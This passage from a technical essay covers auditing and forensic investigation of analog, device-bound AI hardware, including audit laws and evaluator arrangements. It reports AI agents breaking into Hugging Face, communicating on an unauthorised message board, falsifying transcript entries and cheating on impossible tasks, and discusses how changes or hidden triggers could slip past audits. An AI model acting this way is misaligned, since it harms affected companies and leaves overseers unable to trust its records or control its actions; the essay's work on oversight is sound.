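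Cooper and colleagues also explain why such small errors matter. As in digit classification, an error changes the result only if it exceeds the winner's lead. Here the lead is the difference between the logarithms of the two highest token probabilities. Close to a tie, the proportion of tokens with a lead below *x* is roughly 0.1*x*. Changing processors typically shifted the lead by 0.063. About half of such shifts reduce the lead, so the chance that a given token changes is about half of 0.1 × 0.063, or 0.3%. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one change is about 96%.

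Evaluators can also mistake a simpler fault for a hardware effect. One model's standard instructions included the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, processors whose results would otherwise have matched appeared to differ on up to 37.6% of problems. The team kept the date constant in all their reported experiments.

Repeatability slows a server down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the fixed order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that later engineering cut the extra time to about 34%, and calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem". *LLM-42* (2026) points to a problem for everyday use, though, because a single request that needs repeatable results can cut the speed of everything processed with it by 56%. It suggests this may be why people mostly use the technique for debugging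 and verification. An evaluation is a form of verification, so inspectors can usually accept the delay.

*Vosti* (2026) points out that repeatability depends on the software around the model as well as the arithmetic. This software schedules requests and stores partial results, and it must supply the same inputs each time. *DiFR* (2025) explains that once the model, software and device are all fixed, a verifier can run the model again and check for an exact match. But real services often use several types of processor and custom software.

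Companies also change the models they host. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 hosted services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models whose weights are public. Their method can't distinguish a new model from new server equipment, and two companies they asked would not give details. An earlier study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in three months of 2023. Chauvin and colleagues say that this study compared openly different versions, so it is poor evidence of a secret change, although *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites the fall as happening without a change of version.

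An outsider who tests a hosted model may be no surer of repeating the result than one who tests a frozen analog chip, and the chip may be steady enough for average scores. But engineers can remove the causes of variation in a digital model by holding the order of addition and the date constant, and a company can keep the old weight file and run it again on request. These remedies work because the file and the rules of arithmetic specify every operation exactly.

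An analog device has no equivalent specification. The currents in a crossbar column all add at once, so there is no order to specify, and the result depends on components that nobody has measured perfectly. Better engineering can reduce the noise, but Cooper and colleagues find that a tenfold smaller error only makes changes in the output ten times rarer, so no precision short of exactness eliminates them. By the same calculation, an analog language model with similar gaps between its two most likely tokens could repeat a 1,000-token answer without any change 99% of the time only if noise typically changed the ratio of those tokens' probabilities by no more than about 0.02%. Even with quieter components, the learned settings would still suit only one device's flaws. Training for many devices at once can reduce this dependence, but it produces a different learner from the one being examined.

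## Auditing a system that cannot be handed over

When outsiders cannot rerun an evaluation, they depend on an auditor's report. The report has to establish which system the auditor examined, what condition it was in, who did the work, and whether the system now in use is the same one. For a digital model, a short calculation on the weight file is enough to identify the system examined and check whether it is the one now in use. A device-bound learner has no such file, so the auditor has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

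### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The auditor can print the hash of a weight file in the report without revealing any weights. A year later, anyone who holds the deployed file can hash it again. If the two hashes match, no weight has changed.

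Even for a digital model, the hash identifies only a stored file. Someone who sends questions to a company's server cannot tell from the hash which file the server has loaded. The hash also does not cover the software around the model, including its standing instructions, unless the auditor hashes those too.

### Why analog hardware has no equivalent

A physical unclonable function, a circuit whose responses serve as a chip's fingerprint, can show that nobody has swapped the chip. But learning does not alter these responses, so they cannot show whether the chip has learned something dangerous.

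An auditor could instead read out the learned state and hash the resulting list. Suppose the auditor reads 262,144 cells, the number in one core of IBM's phase-change chip, and rounds each reading to the nearest step before hashing. If the noise in a reading is 1% of a step and the true values are spread evenly, about 1.1% of the cells, or about 3,000, will round differently the next time. A change in one cell is enough to change the hash. To have an even chance of getting the same hash twice, the auditor would need noise about 430,000 times smaller than a step.

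Cryptographers have a method for avoiding this problem. At the first reading, the auditor stores how far each value lies from the middle of its step, and subtracts that offset from every later reading. The adjusted reading of an unchanged cell is then near the middle of a step, so ordinary noise does not change the hash. However, a deliberate change smaller than half a step does not change the hash either, and larger drift still can. With steps of 6 µS, a cell can drift by up to 3 µS in either direction without changing the hash. Of the memristors that Renaudineau and colleagues tracked for 90 days, 9.3% moved by at least 3 µS.

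### Partial substitutes

The auditor can give up on an exact match and ask whether two readouts are close enough. If g_i is the first reading of cell *i*, h_i the later one, and σ the standard deviation of the noise in a single reading, a simple measure of change over N cells is

D = (1/N) Σ_i ((h_i − g_i)/σ)².

For an unchanged device, D averages 2 because both readings contain noise. With 262,144 cells, it typically varies by 0.0055, so the auditor could set the limit at 2.017. This limit would catch any large change across many cells, but it would miss a change of ten times the noise in 40 cells, which would raise D by 0.015. The auditor should therefore also check the largest difference in any single cell.

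Small coordinated changes are harder to catch. If every cell moves by a tenth of the noise, D rises by only 0.01 and the device will usually pass. In an output that sums 1,000 of these cells, the changes largely cancel for most inputs, but for an input that lines up with them they add to 100σ, about three times the effect of independent noise on the same sum. Programming errors would make such fine changes hard to write by hand, but continued learning consists of small coordinated changes. Averaging many readings lowers σ and tightens the test, but the limit must still allow for drift.

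An auditor can check a device's behaviour directly with a fixed set of test questions, without reading out its weights. If two ordinary runs of the device give different answers to 1% of 3,000 questions, about 30 answers will differ by chance, give or take five or six, so the auditor might raise the alarm at 46. The auditor would then miss learning that changed a further 0.5% of answers about half the time. The auditor would almost certainly miss a response to one secret trigger, because they would not know which question to include. The auditor should also keep some of the questions secret from the developer.

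Tamper seals show whether someone has opened the case. They are of little use against learning, because a device can learn from ordinary inputs with its case shut. They become useful once the device has a plasticity freeze, since the auditor can seal the freeze switch and the connections used to write to the cells.

For a device that has to keep learning, the developer can keep a signed update log. Each entry e_k records an update, and the device computes

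h_k = H(h_{k−1}, e_k),

where H is a hash function and h_{k−1} is the result for the previous entry. The device signs each result with a secret key. Nobody can then delete or alter an old entry without breaking every later link. But the log proves only what the logging circuit recorded. A circuit whose components all adjust themselves continuously has no separate updates to list, and replaying a complete list of its inputs on another device would not reproduce its state. The learner itself must also have no way to write to the log. METR (2026) argues that developers should treat observability tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

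These methods fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. Together, a unique chip response, an intact seal on the freeze control and an unchanged baseline are good evidence that a device has not been swapped or retrained. They are still weaker evidence than a matching hash, which also rules out changes nobody thought to test for.

### An audit procedure

1. Agree in writing on the claim under audit, the conditions of use, and the limits for every comparison. Do this before anyone sees results.
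2. Go to the device. Record its serial number, its unclonable responses and the condition of its seals. Hash every digital part, including the control software, the converter settings and any digital layers.
3. Open a custody record of everyone who handles the device, every input it receives, every loss of power, and its temperature and supply voltages.
4. Freeze learning and run the baseline twice. The baseline consists of the fixed questions and, if the hardware allows it, a state fingerprint.
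5. Inspect the device, leaving any test that could alter it until last.
6. Repeat the baseline and compare it with the first two runs.
7. Seal the freeze control, sign the record, and state in the report what would make it invalid.

If the final baseline differs by more than noise explains, the auditor does not know when the change happened, and every result since the last good baseline is in doubt. Over a ten-day inspection, taking a short baseline each evening limits the loss to one day's work. If the developer will not let the auditor take the readings away, the auditor can leave them on site and keep only a hash of the recorded list. The list is an ordinary file, so its hash is stable, and the auditor can use it later to check whether anyone has edited the list.

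Unlike the audit of a digital model, this procedure examines the same machine that will go into service, so nobody can submit one version for audit and deploy another. Only people who can see the machine have this assurance. A remote customer would need to confirm its identity over the network by checking for responses that no other machine can reproduce. The audit also takes the only working system out of use, and a developer who loses income each day will press for a short audit.

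A new audit is due if someone lifts the freeze, a seal breaks, the log has a gap, the device is repaired or recalibrated, the device has been outside its tested temperature range, a routine baseline exceeds its limit, or the report expires. A system that has to learn in service would meet the first condition at once, so the parties need a rule for how much change an audit can cover.

### Medical devices that keep learning

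Medical regulators have already had to write a rule of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally authorises a device based on evidence about one version of it, and a significant change requires a new submission. In 2019 the agency distinguished "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, from adaptive ones, and noted that the AI software it had authorised was typically locked.

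Congress changed the law in 2022 to let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, but it needs one for any change outside the plan. The FDA's guidance, completed in December 2024, allows for changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ from one installed device to another, both of which are normal for a device-bound learner.

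An auditor could borrow the idea by approving limits instead of a fixed state. The auditor might allow a device to learn new vocabulary, for example, as long as its answers to a set of safety questions stay within a stated tolerance. A manufacturer of digital software can test a new version before it reaches patients and restore the old one if the test fails. But a device that learns in use has already changed by the time anyone tests it, and without a snapshot nobody can undo the change. The precedent therefore fits best if the device learns only in scheduled sessions, after which the operator freezes it, tests it and returns it to service. Even then, a failed test could leave the operator with no usable system.

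### What the audit laws assume

Today's laws concern large digital models, and device-bound hardware is still far from that scale. The wording of these laws still matters because a developer of such hardware would first check whether they apply.

The European Union provides for the deepest access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 92*), officials may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and may request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. They have been able to use this power since August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what a request may cover, including model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The access may be as broad as that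 of the provider's own employees.

This text depends on access, but access to weights is only one of its options. The phrase about system state would fit a device-bound learner well, though officials would be modifying the only copy of the system. Two other provisions would cause problems, the first being that a request may set a minimum throughput, which one machine might be unable to meet. A request may also require the provider to switch off logging that could track the evaluation, which would leave a gap in the custody record of a device that learns from its inputs. The evaluators should therefore keep the log themselves during that period.

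The regulation also requires providers to ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. Its wording does not settle whether hardware with no readout is such a constraint. A regulator could argue that it is, and the provider could reply that having to grant access to a model does not oblige it to build a different one.

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines whether the developer has met the law's requirements, such as publishing and following a safety framework, and is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary".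 The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The law is thus written mainly for a review of documents. An auditor could complete the work without running the model, so the absence of a weight file would hardly affect it.

The definitions are a larger problem. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", but a crossbar that multiplies by letting current flow performs neither kind of operation. According to Levi and colleagues, California and New York use the same measure. A system that began as a large digital model would remain covered, because the Illinois count includes the original training. A system trained entirely on analog hardware might not be covered, however capable it was. The act also defines a model weight as a "numerical parameter", and it is unclear whether that describes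 a conductance that nobody has measured.

One clause is relevant to continued learning because it requires the developer's framework to explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. For a device-bound learner, an auditor should expect that explanation to include measured limits, like those in a medical change plan.

California's AB 1405, enacted on September 9 (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bars unregistered people from auditing the internal controls that state law requires for AI systems. A companion law, SB 813, sets out how independent organisations can check AI systems for compliance, as CIO Dive reports. AB 1405 creates no right to a copy or to the running system, and is mostly written for audits of documents and records. But the audit report must describe any material gaps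 in the available evidence, systems or access, which for a device-bound learner would include a learned state that cannot be read. Auditors must also keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, by which time the device may have failed.

These laws specify in some detail who may audit. Illinois forbids a financial interest between auditor and developer, California bars auditors from assessing their own work, and the European Commission looks at an expert's contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Neither state law expressly requires the report to identify the exact version or state of the model examined. An auditor can identify a digital model by adding a hash to the report, but identifying a model on analog hardware would take most of the procedure above. In Illinois, outsiders may also see little of the result, because the developer publishes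 a redacted report and, as DLA Piper (2026) points out, no state body has an explicit right to the full one.

More duties may follow. MLex (2026) mentions a bipartisan federal bill introduced in July and quotes policy analyst Justine Gluck, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and the arrangements since then have differed. On October 15 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

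This arrangement relies on access, which an evaluator would need to audit a device-bound learner. But NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that model architecture remains off limits. On analog hardware, the architecture includes the wiring and the measurement points. An evaluator who could not see them would have trouble interpreting a list of conductances, or even knowing which parts it omits.

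The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first evaluator, although Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two already ran a joint business group. An evaluator's independence will matter more for hardware that only one laboratory owns, because no second team can check the first team's findings on a copy.

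OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that the pilots are short, that they give evaluators much less access than employees have, and that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

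OpenAI's terms depend more on copies than any of the laws do. The evaluators get access to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. METR will sample these to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Hardware trained in place leaves no checkpoints unless someone reads out its state during training. To do the same work on such a device, METR's staff would have to be in the laboratory while it was training, or rely on the measurements the developer chose to keep.

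## Investigating an incident when no snapshot exists

An auditor can choose when to examine a device, but an investigator starts after something has gone wrong. With a digital model, the investigator preserves the exact version involved, collects the logs, and runs the model again on the inputs from the incident. If the failure recurs, the investigator changes one factor at a time to see which matter. Suppose a robot arm hits a worker in a yellow jacket. If a digital model controls the arm, the investigator can rerun it on the same camera images with the jacket recoloured, or with the worker a metre further away, as often as necessary. If a device-bound learner controls the arm, the learned state exists only in that arm and may have changed since the accident.

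### Evidence in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI then identified the models as its own. In a later summary, OpenAI says that the main driver was a research model it used only internally, and that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its account.

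Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Two work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They had about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

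| Question | Evidence that helped to answer it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What happened at Hugging Face? | Hugging Face's event records | They did not identify the model |
| How many agents took part? | Messages, traced to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them | Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere |
| In what order did they act? | Transcripts with start and end times, from which the investigators estimated the times between | Small errors in timing |
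| Why did they do it? | The reasoning in the transcripts | AI agents did much of the reading and made mistakes |
| Would they have done something worse? | None | The question was out of scope, and the investigators could not query the main model |

The investigators also had to check whether the records were complete and accurate. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had written each one, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. These were small tests and easy to spot, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that agents had deleted other records. Some evidence was lost before the investigation began, when OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server where agents were leaving messages. It made the switch on July 6 while dealing with an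 earlier problem, and this erased the messages already there.

Many of the agents had received tasks impossible to complete as instructed, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that this drove them to look for ways to cheat. The natural test would be to rerun the same model with only solvable tasks, but the investigators could not do this, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to the model either. The transcripts make the explanation convincing, but it rests on what the agents wrote rather than on an experiment.

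According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which could take weeks or months. The investigators would need checkpoints from before and after each run or, for a device-bound learner, readouts taken at the time.

### The first hours with a device-bound learner

No one appears to have investigated an accident with such hardware, so the procedure below combines ordinary forensic practice with the measurements on small devices described earlier. Digital forensics specialists collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. On a computer, they copy the working memory before the disk, and the disk before the backups.

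1. Stop learning and note the time.
2. Keep the power on, and hold the supply voltages and the temperature steady.
3. Save the most volatile evidence.
4. Read out as much of the learned state as the hardware allows.
5. Test the device's behaviour, from the least disturbing test to the most disturbing.

If the device has no plasticity freeze, the investigator has to block whatever drives its learning. For a circuit that uses coupled learning, it is enough in principle to stop nudging the outputs towards the right answers, because the rule acts on the difference between its two phases, and without the nudge the phases are the same.

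The investigator should leave the power on unless the device is dangerous, because switching it off could erase the evidence if the learned state is stored as charge on transistor gates. Memristors and phase-change cells keep their conductance without power, but switching the device off would still change its temperature and might change how the converters behave.

The signals still present in the circuit are the most volatile evidence, followed by learned values held as charge and then by recently programmed conductances, which drift faster than older ones. One of the low-drift phase-change cells described earlier loses 2.4% of its conductance between one minute and one hour after programming, whereas a cell last programmed 100 days earlier loses less than 0.1% over the next 15 days. If the logs show which parts learned most recently, the investigator should read those parts first. The control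 software, converter settings and wiring can wait, but a recorder that overwrites its oldest entries should be read soon, because it may lose an hour of history for every hour of delay.

Readout comes before behavioural tests because it usually disturbs the cells less. Three readouts of a crossbar are enough for a rough estimate of the noise, and they send three pulses through each cell. A test with 10,000 inputs can send 10,000 pulses through each cell, and some memristors switch state after fewer than ten reads.

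The gentlest useful test is to replay the recorded inputs from the incident several times with learning frozen. The replay should start a few minutes before the failure in case the circuit retains traces of earlier inputs. The investigator can then change one factor in those inputs, vary the temperature and supply voltages within their normal range, and hold internal signals at fixed values, in that order. The last steps are rewriting the learned state, letting the device learn again and cutting it open. A short baseline test after each stage shows whether that stage changed the device.

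If the arm again swings at the worker's position, the investigator has strong evidence that its present state can produce the failure. If it does not, the investigator learns much less, because the collision may have produced an error signal that taught the arm to keep away before anyone pressed the freeze switch. The failure may also be rare. After 50 replays without a failure, its rate in those conditions could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

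### Replaying the history into a second device

A developer who has logged every input might hope to recreate the first device by feeding the log to a new one. Let s_t be the learned state after *t* inputs, x_t the next input, and *d* the device's fixed peculiarities. Learning then follows

s_(t+1) = s_t + g(s_t, x_t; d) + ε_t,

where *g* is the change that the learning rule makes on that device and ε_t is random error. The log supplies only the inputs x_t.

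A second device trained on the same examples has different defects, so the same input changes its state by a different amount. Its random errors differ too. Suppose a learned value receives a million updates, each with an independent error of 0.01% of full range. If nothing corrects these errors, they add up to about 10% of full range, and the two devices end up about 14% apart. Learning corrects errors that cause wrong answers on the training examples, but not errors that leave those answers unaffected. The second device could therefore learn the same task and still act differently in an unusual situation, which may be the kind that led to the accident.

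The state s_t also appears on the right-hand side of the equation, so each change depends on earlier ones. This path dependence can magnify small accidents early in learning. For example, suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and its probability of going left equals the share of its past passes that went left, counting one imaginary pass on each side at the start. After thousands of passes, its preference settles, but is equally likely to be any share from 0 to 100%. This is a standard result for the probability model known as Pólya's urn. Two identical robots following this rule would differ by 33 percentage points on average.

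A robot's actions also determine what it sees next. If the first robot went left, its log contains images from the left side, so a second robot that would have gone right has to learn from images that do not match its own choices.

Real devices may be less erratic than this example. How far they diverge will depend on the learning rule, as it did in Dupuis and colleagues' memristor simulations.

A replay can still show what a given history tends to do to devices of this design. Suppose investigators replay the full log into ten new devices and eight develop the fault, but when they leave out one suspicious week, only one of ten others does. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 0.5% of the time, so that week probably helps to cause the fault in such devices. It may not have done so in the original device, which could have been an exception. If none of the ten devices with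 the full log develops the fault, the same history could still produce it in up to 26% of devices, at 95% confidence.

These experiments need a complete log and unused devices with the same factory settings as the original. If the hardware cannot accept inputs faster than it originally received them, replaying a year of learning takes a year.

### When the original device is gone

A fire can destroy the device, and another month of learning can replace the state investigators need. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, ask three questions about any robot accident: what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and other volunteers investigated it by interviewing the wearer and witnesses and examining the robot's recorded data.

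When a device-bound learner is lost, investigators can use the remaining evidence to answer the first question much better than the second. The table lists the most secure conclusion first.

| Conclusion | Best remaining evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What the device received and did, and in what order | Logs and witnesses | Gaps and false entries |
| Whether this design tends to develop the fault, and whether a remedy helps | Sister devices | The original may have been an exception |
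| Why this device acted as it did | An earlier surrogate, run on the logged inputs | The surrogate may not have matched the device by then |
| Whether this device had other dangerous behaviour | Little or none | Nobody can test it any more |

Logs alone can sometimes establish the cause. If they show that the camera froze two seconds before the arm moved, the investigator may not need to know how the arm's learned state worked. If the camera was working and the arm still moved towards the worker, the logs narrow the fault to somewhere between the image and the command but do not show what caused it.

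Sister devices are most useful for prevention. Investigators can change the training, expose the devices to similar experiences and count how many still develop the fault. A sister device with the same factory settings but a different history is good evidence about manufacturing faults, but not about anything the original learned in the field.

An earlier surrogate comes third because it may no longer match the device, which could have drifted or learned since the surrogate was made. Investigators can check this by running the surrogate on the logged inputs from the device's last day and comparing its outputs with the logged ones. If the outputs agree closely and the surrogate also reproduces the failure, investigators can look for explanations by changing one factor at a time in the surrogate, though these remain hypotheses about the device. If the surrogate does not reproduce the failure,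 the cause may be a detail of the device that it never copied.

If a device has kept learning since the incident, investigators can still inspect its fixed parts, because a broken converter stays broken even if the network has learned to work around it. If the failure still occurs, they can study it on the original hardware, though later learning may now be causing it. If the failure no longer occurs, they cannot tell whether the learned state caused it.

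### What a recorder should have kept

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes such a box for robots with a separate module for ethical reasoning. The box would record the module's internal states before an accident, so that an investigator could find out exactly why the robot had made a wrong decision. This is a reasonable expectation if the states correspond to reasoning that a person can follow. In a device-bound learner, the states may be thousands of voltages, and a recording of them would not by itself explain the decision.

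*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. The recorder stores dated entries that can include sensor readings, camera frames, the movements the robot's controller commanded, the movements that followed, and a code and reason for each decision. When full, it overwrites the oldest entry. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording does not affect the robot.

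The draft would need three changes for a device-bound learner. It has no standard field for the learned state, although manufacturers can define their own fields. All the fields for sensing, movement and decisions are optional, so a recorder could comply and still contain almost nothing useful. Each entry ends with a checksum that can reveal accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who alters an entry can calculate a matching checksum. Given the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case, a signed log like the one an auditor would want seems a sensible minimum.

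One-way recording is also harder on analog hardware, because measuring a voltage draws a little current from the circuit. Thompson and Layzell sometimes changed the evolved circuit's behaviour when they routed its signals to an outside pin. The recorder should therefore be connected before training, so that the device learns with it attached.

A recorder that receives 1 megabyte (MB) per second for 30 days needs

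1 MB/s × 86,400 s/day × 30 days = 2,592,000 MB,

or about 2.6 terabytes (TB), which fits on one ordinary disk. But 1 MB per second is a small fraction of what happens inside a chip. If all 64 cores of IBM's phase-change chip ran without a pause, each would produce 256 numbers every 512 nanoseconds. At one byte per number, this is 32 gigabytes (GB) per second, or 32,000 times what the recorder can accept. The designers have to choose which signals to keep before they know what will go wrong.

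Periodic readouts take far less space. The chip has about 16.8 million cells, so one readout at a byte per cell takes 16.8 MB. Hourly readouts for 30 days take 12 GB, less than 0.5% of the recorder's storage. They would show to within an hour when a large change in the cells happened, though they would fall short of a full snapshot. Filling the recorder with readouts would allow one every 17 seconds, or about 154,000 in 30 days. Renaudineau and colleagues tested their memristors with about 45,000 reads, so reading could disturb the cells enough to be a problem long before storage ran out.

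Thirty days may also be too short. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the July breach, and OpenAI's technical report traces unexpected communication between agents back to May. OpenAI collected the main set of messages on July 20. A 30-day recorder stopped that day would have kept nothing from May, while a 90-day recorder, which needs 7.8 TB, would have kept the whole month.

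### Article 73 and a device that changes as it runs

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report and investigate serious incidents, such as deaths. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that changes the system and could distort later work on the causes, but it does not have to wait for their permission.

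The reporting duty took effect on August 2, 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also states. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, did not change that date but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The duty is therefore in force but probably applies to few systems so far.

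Its coverage will remain uneven after that. Systems first sold before the postponed rules apply stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Under a recital, later units of the same type and model are also exempt while the design stays the same. The regulation does not specify whether learning on the device counts as a change of design. If such learning doesn't count, a device-bound learner could change a great deal and remain exempt. The warehouse arm would come under machinery law, and the Commission must add requirements reflecting Article 73 to that law by August 2028. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights.

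Almost any test alters a covered device that learns whenever it runs. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists factors to consider, including hardware replacements, configuration changes, overwritten data and anything that affects the ability to reconstruct events. The law called for final guidance by August 2, 2025, but Latvia's central bank still lists the document as a draft.

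Under a literal reading of the draft, freezing the device is a configuration change, so the provider should notify the authorities before taking this first step of the forensic procedure. Until the device is frozen, however, it keeps learning and overwrites the evidence. The better reading is that a freeze preserves the system for investigation and is not an investigation that alters it, but a provider can avoid the argument by sending a short notice at the moment it freezes the device.

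It is less clear whether a provider may leave the device in service. Article 73 restricts investigations and does not mention ordinary use, but the draft guidance treats any change that could harm the authorities' assessment as an alteration that requires notice. On that reading, a provider would have to inform the authorities before letting the arm go back to work and learn for another week.

Article 73's reporting deadlines also suit a system that stays the same while people decide what to do. The provider must report once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. With a device-bound learner, establishing the link may require tests that alter the evidence.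 The article allows an incomplete first report, so the provider should send one as soon as it suspects a link, attach its plan for the readout and tests, and start them before drift removes more of the learned state.

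## Designing hardware that can export its state

Investigators can freeze a device and read out its learned state only if its designers planned for this. Most of the necessary features already exist, either in digital chips or in analog chips that engineers program from a file. Each feature takes up chip area, uses energy or slows the device, which reduces the efficiency that is the main reason to build device-bound hardware.

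| Feature | What it gives an inspector | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read ports and converters | Learned state and internal signals as numbers | Chip area, and energy for each reading |
| Scan chains and test ports | Exact contents of the digital parts | Extra switches, and a way in for attackers |
| Plasticity freeze | A state that learning cannot change during a test | One switch, or one per element |
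| Periodic checkpoints | Earlier states to compare or restore | Pauses in service, and storage |
| Update log | Order and timing of learned changes | Storage |
| Temperature and voltage sensors | Conditions behind each reading | A little area |
| Write access | Interventions, and restoring a saved state | Wear, and the risk of tampering |

Nobody appears to have measured what scan chains, freezes or sensors cost on an analog learner. The evidence on converters is much better.

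### Converters and read ports

*Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025) reports that converters take up to 60% of the energy in current analog in-memory chips. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) cites an analysis of the ISAAC design, in which converters and other supporting circuits took about half the energy and a third of the area. If converters in constant use take 60% of a chip's energy, removing them would make the chip at most 2.5 times as energy-efficient.

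A converter that works only during inspections uses hardly any energy between them, but it still takes up area. Designers can save area by connecting several columns to each converter. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) points out that sharing one among M columns cuts throughput M-fold. That is a serious loss in normal operation but tolerable in a daily readout. Designers can also save area by building the converters out of memory cells. In a design simulated for *In-Memory ADC-Based Nonlinear Activation Quantization for Efficient In-Memory Computing* (2026), 128 such converters covered 3.3% of the array's area, compared with 23% in an earlier design. But they gave only 4-bit results, which is coarse for a copy of the weights.

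Once noise limits an analog-to-digital converter, each added bit of precision quadruples the energy per reading. Kavishwar and Shanbhag simulated a circuit that adds up 256 one-bit products, and found a way to use three fewer bits while making the results more accurate. By the fourfold rule, that would cut the energy per reading by a factor of 64. Their method fits the converter's range to the most common sums. In their model, a sum averages 64 with a standard deviation of about 7, so a range of, say, 40 to 88 would cover nearly all of them. But a single cell contributes 0 or 1, and this converter would give its lowest reading for both. To read individual cells, an inspector would need a converter with an adjustable range, or a slower and more precise one kept for readouts.

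*Ferroelectric Hafnium Oxide for In-Memory Computing* explains that the usual way to read a ferroelectric capacitor can reverse its stored state, so the circuit has to restore the value afterwards. A power failure before the circuit restores the value could destroy part of the learned state. Capacitors with two different electrodes avoid this because a signal too weak to reverse the state can still read it.

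### Freezes, logs and access to the digital parts

Chip makers can already read a chip's digital parts through a scan chain. In test mode, a switch beside each one-bit storage element links the elements into a chain. Each clock tick moves every bit one place along, until all of them have come out through one pin. Reading a million bits at 50 MHz takes 20 milliseconds. On a device-bound learner, a scan chain would give the exact converter settings and control values. Makers already use scan chains to find manufacturing faults, so an inspector mainly needs the port to keep working after the sale.

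A plasticity freeze can be simple if all writing depends on one supply. In *Mixed-precision deep learning based on computational memory*, Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020) trained a network on a phase-change chip whose programming voltage comes from a separate circuit board. Disconnecting that voltage should stop all writing but not reading, which uses another voltage. A self-adjusting circuit has no such shared supply and may need a switch on every edge. The freeze also has to stop any digital part of the learning. If it only blocks the programming pulses, the controller will keep adding up changes and send them all to the array when the freeze ends.

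An update log needs little storage and energy if learning changes few cells at a time. Nandakumar and colleagues estimate that one version of their design would program one cell for every two training images. At 8 bytes per entry, a log of the full 1.8-million-image training run would take 7.2 MB. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) models transfers to off-chip memory at 3.97 picojoules per bit. At that rate, logging would add about 0.15% to the estimated training energy. The log would record which pulses the controller sent but not how much each one changed the conductance.

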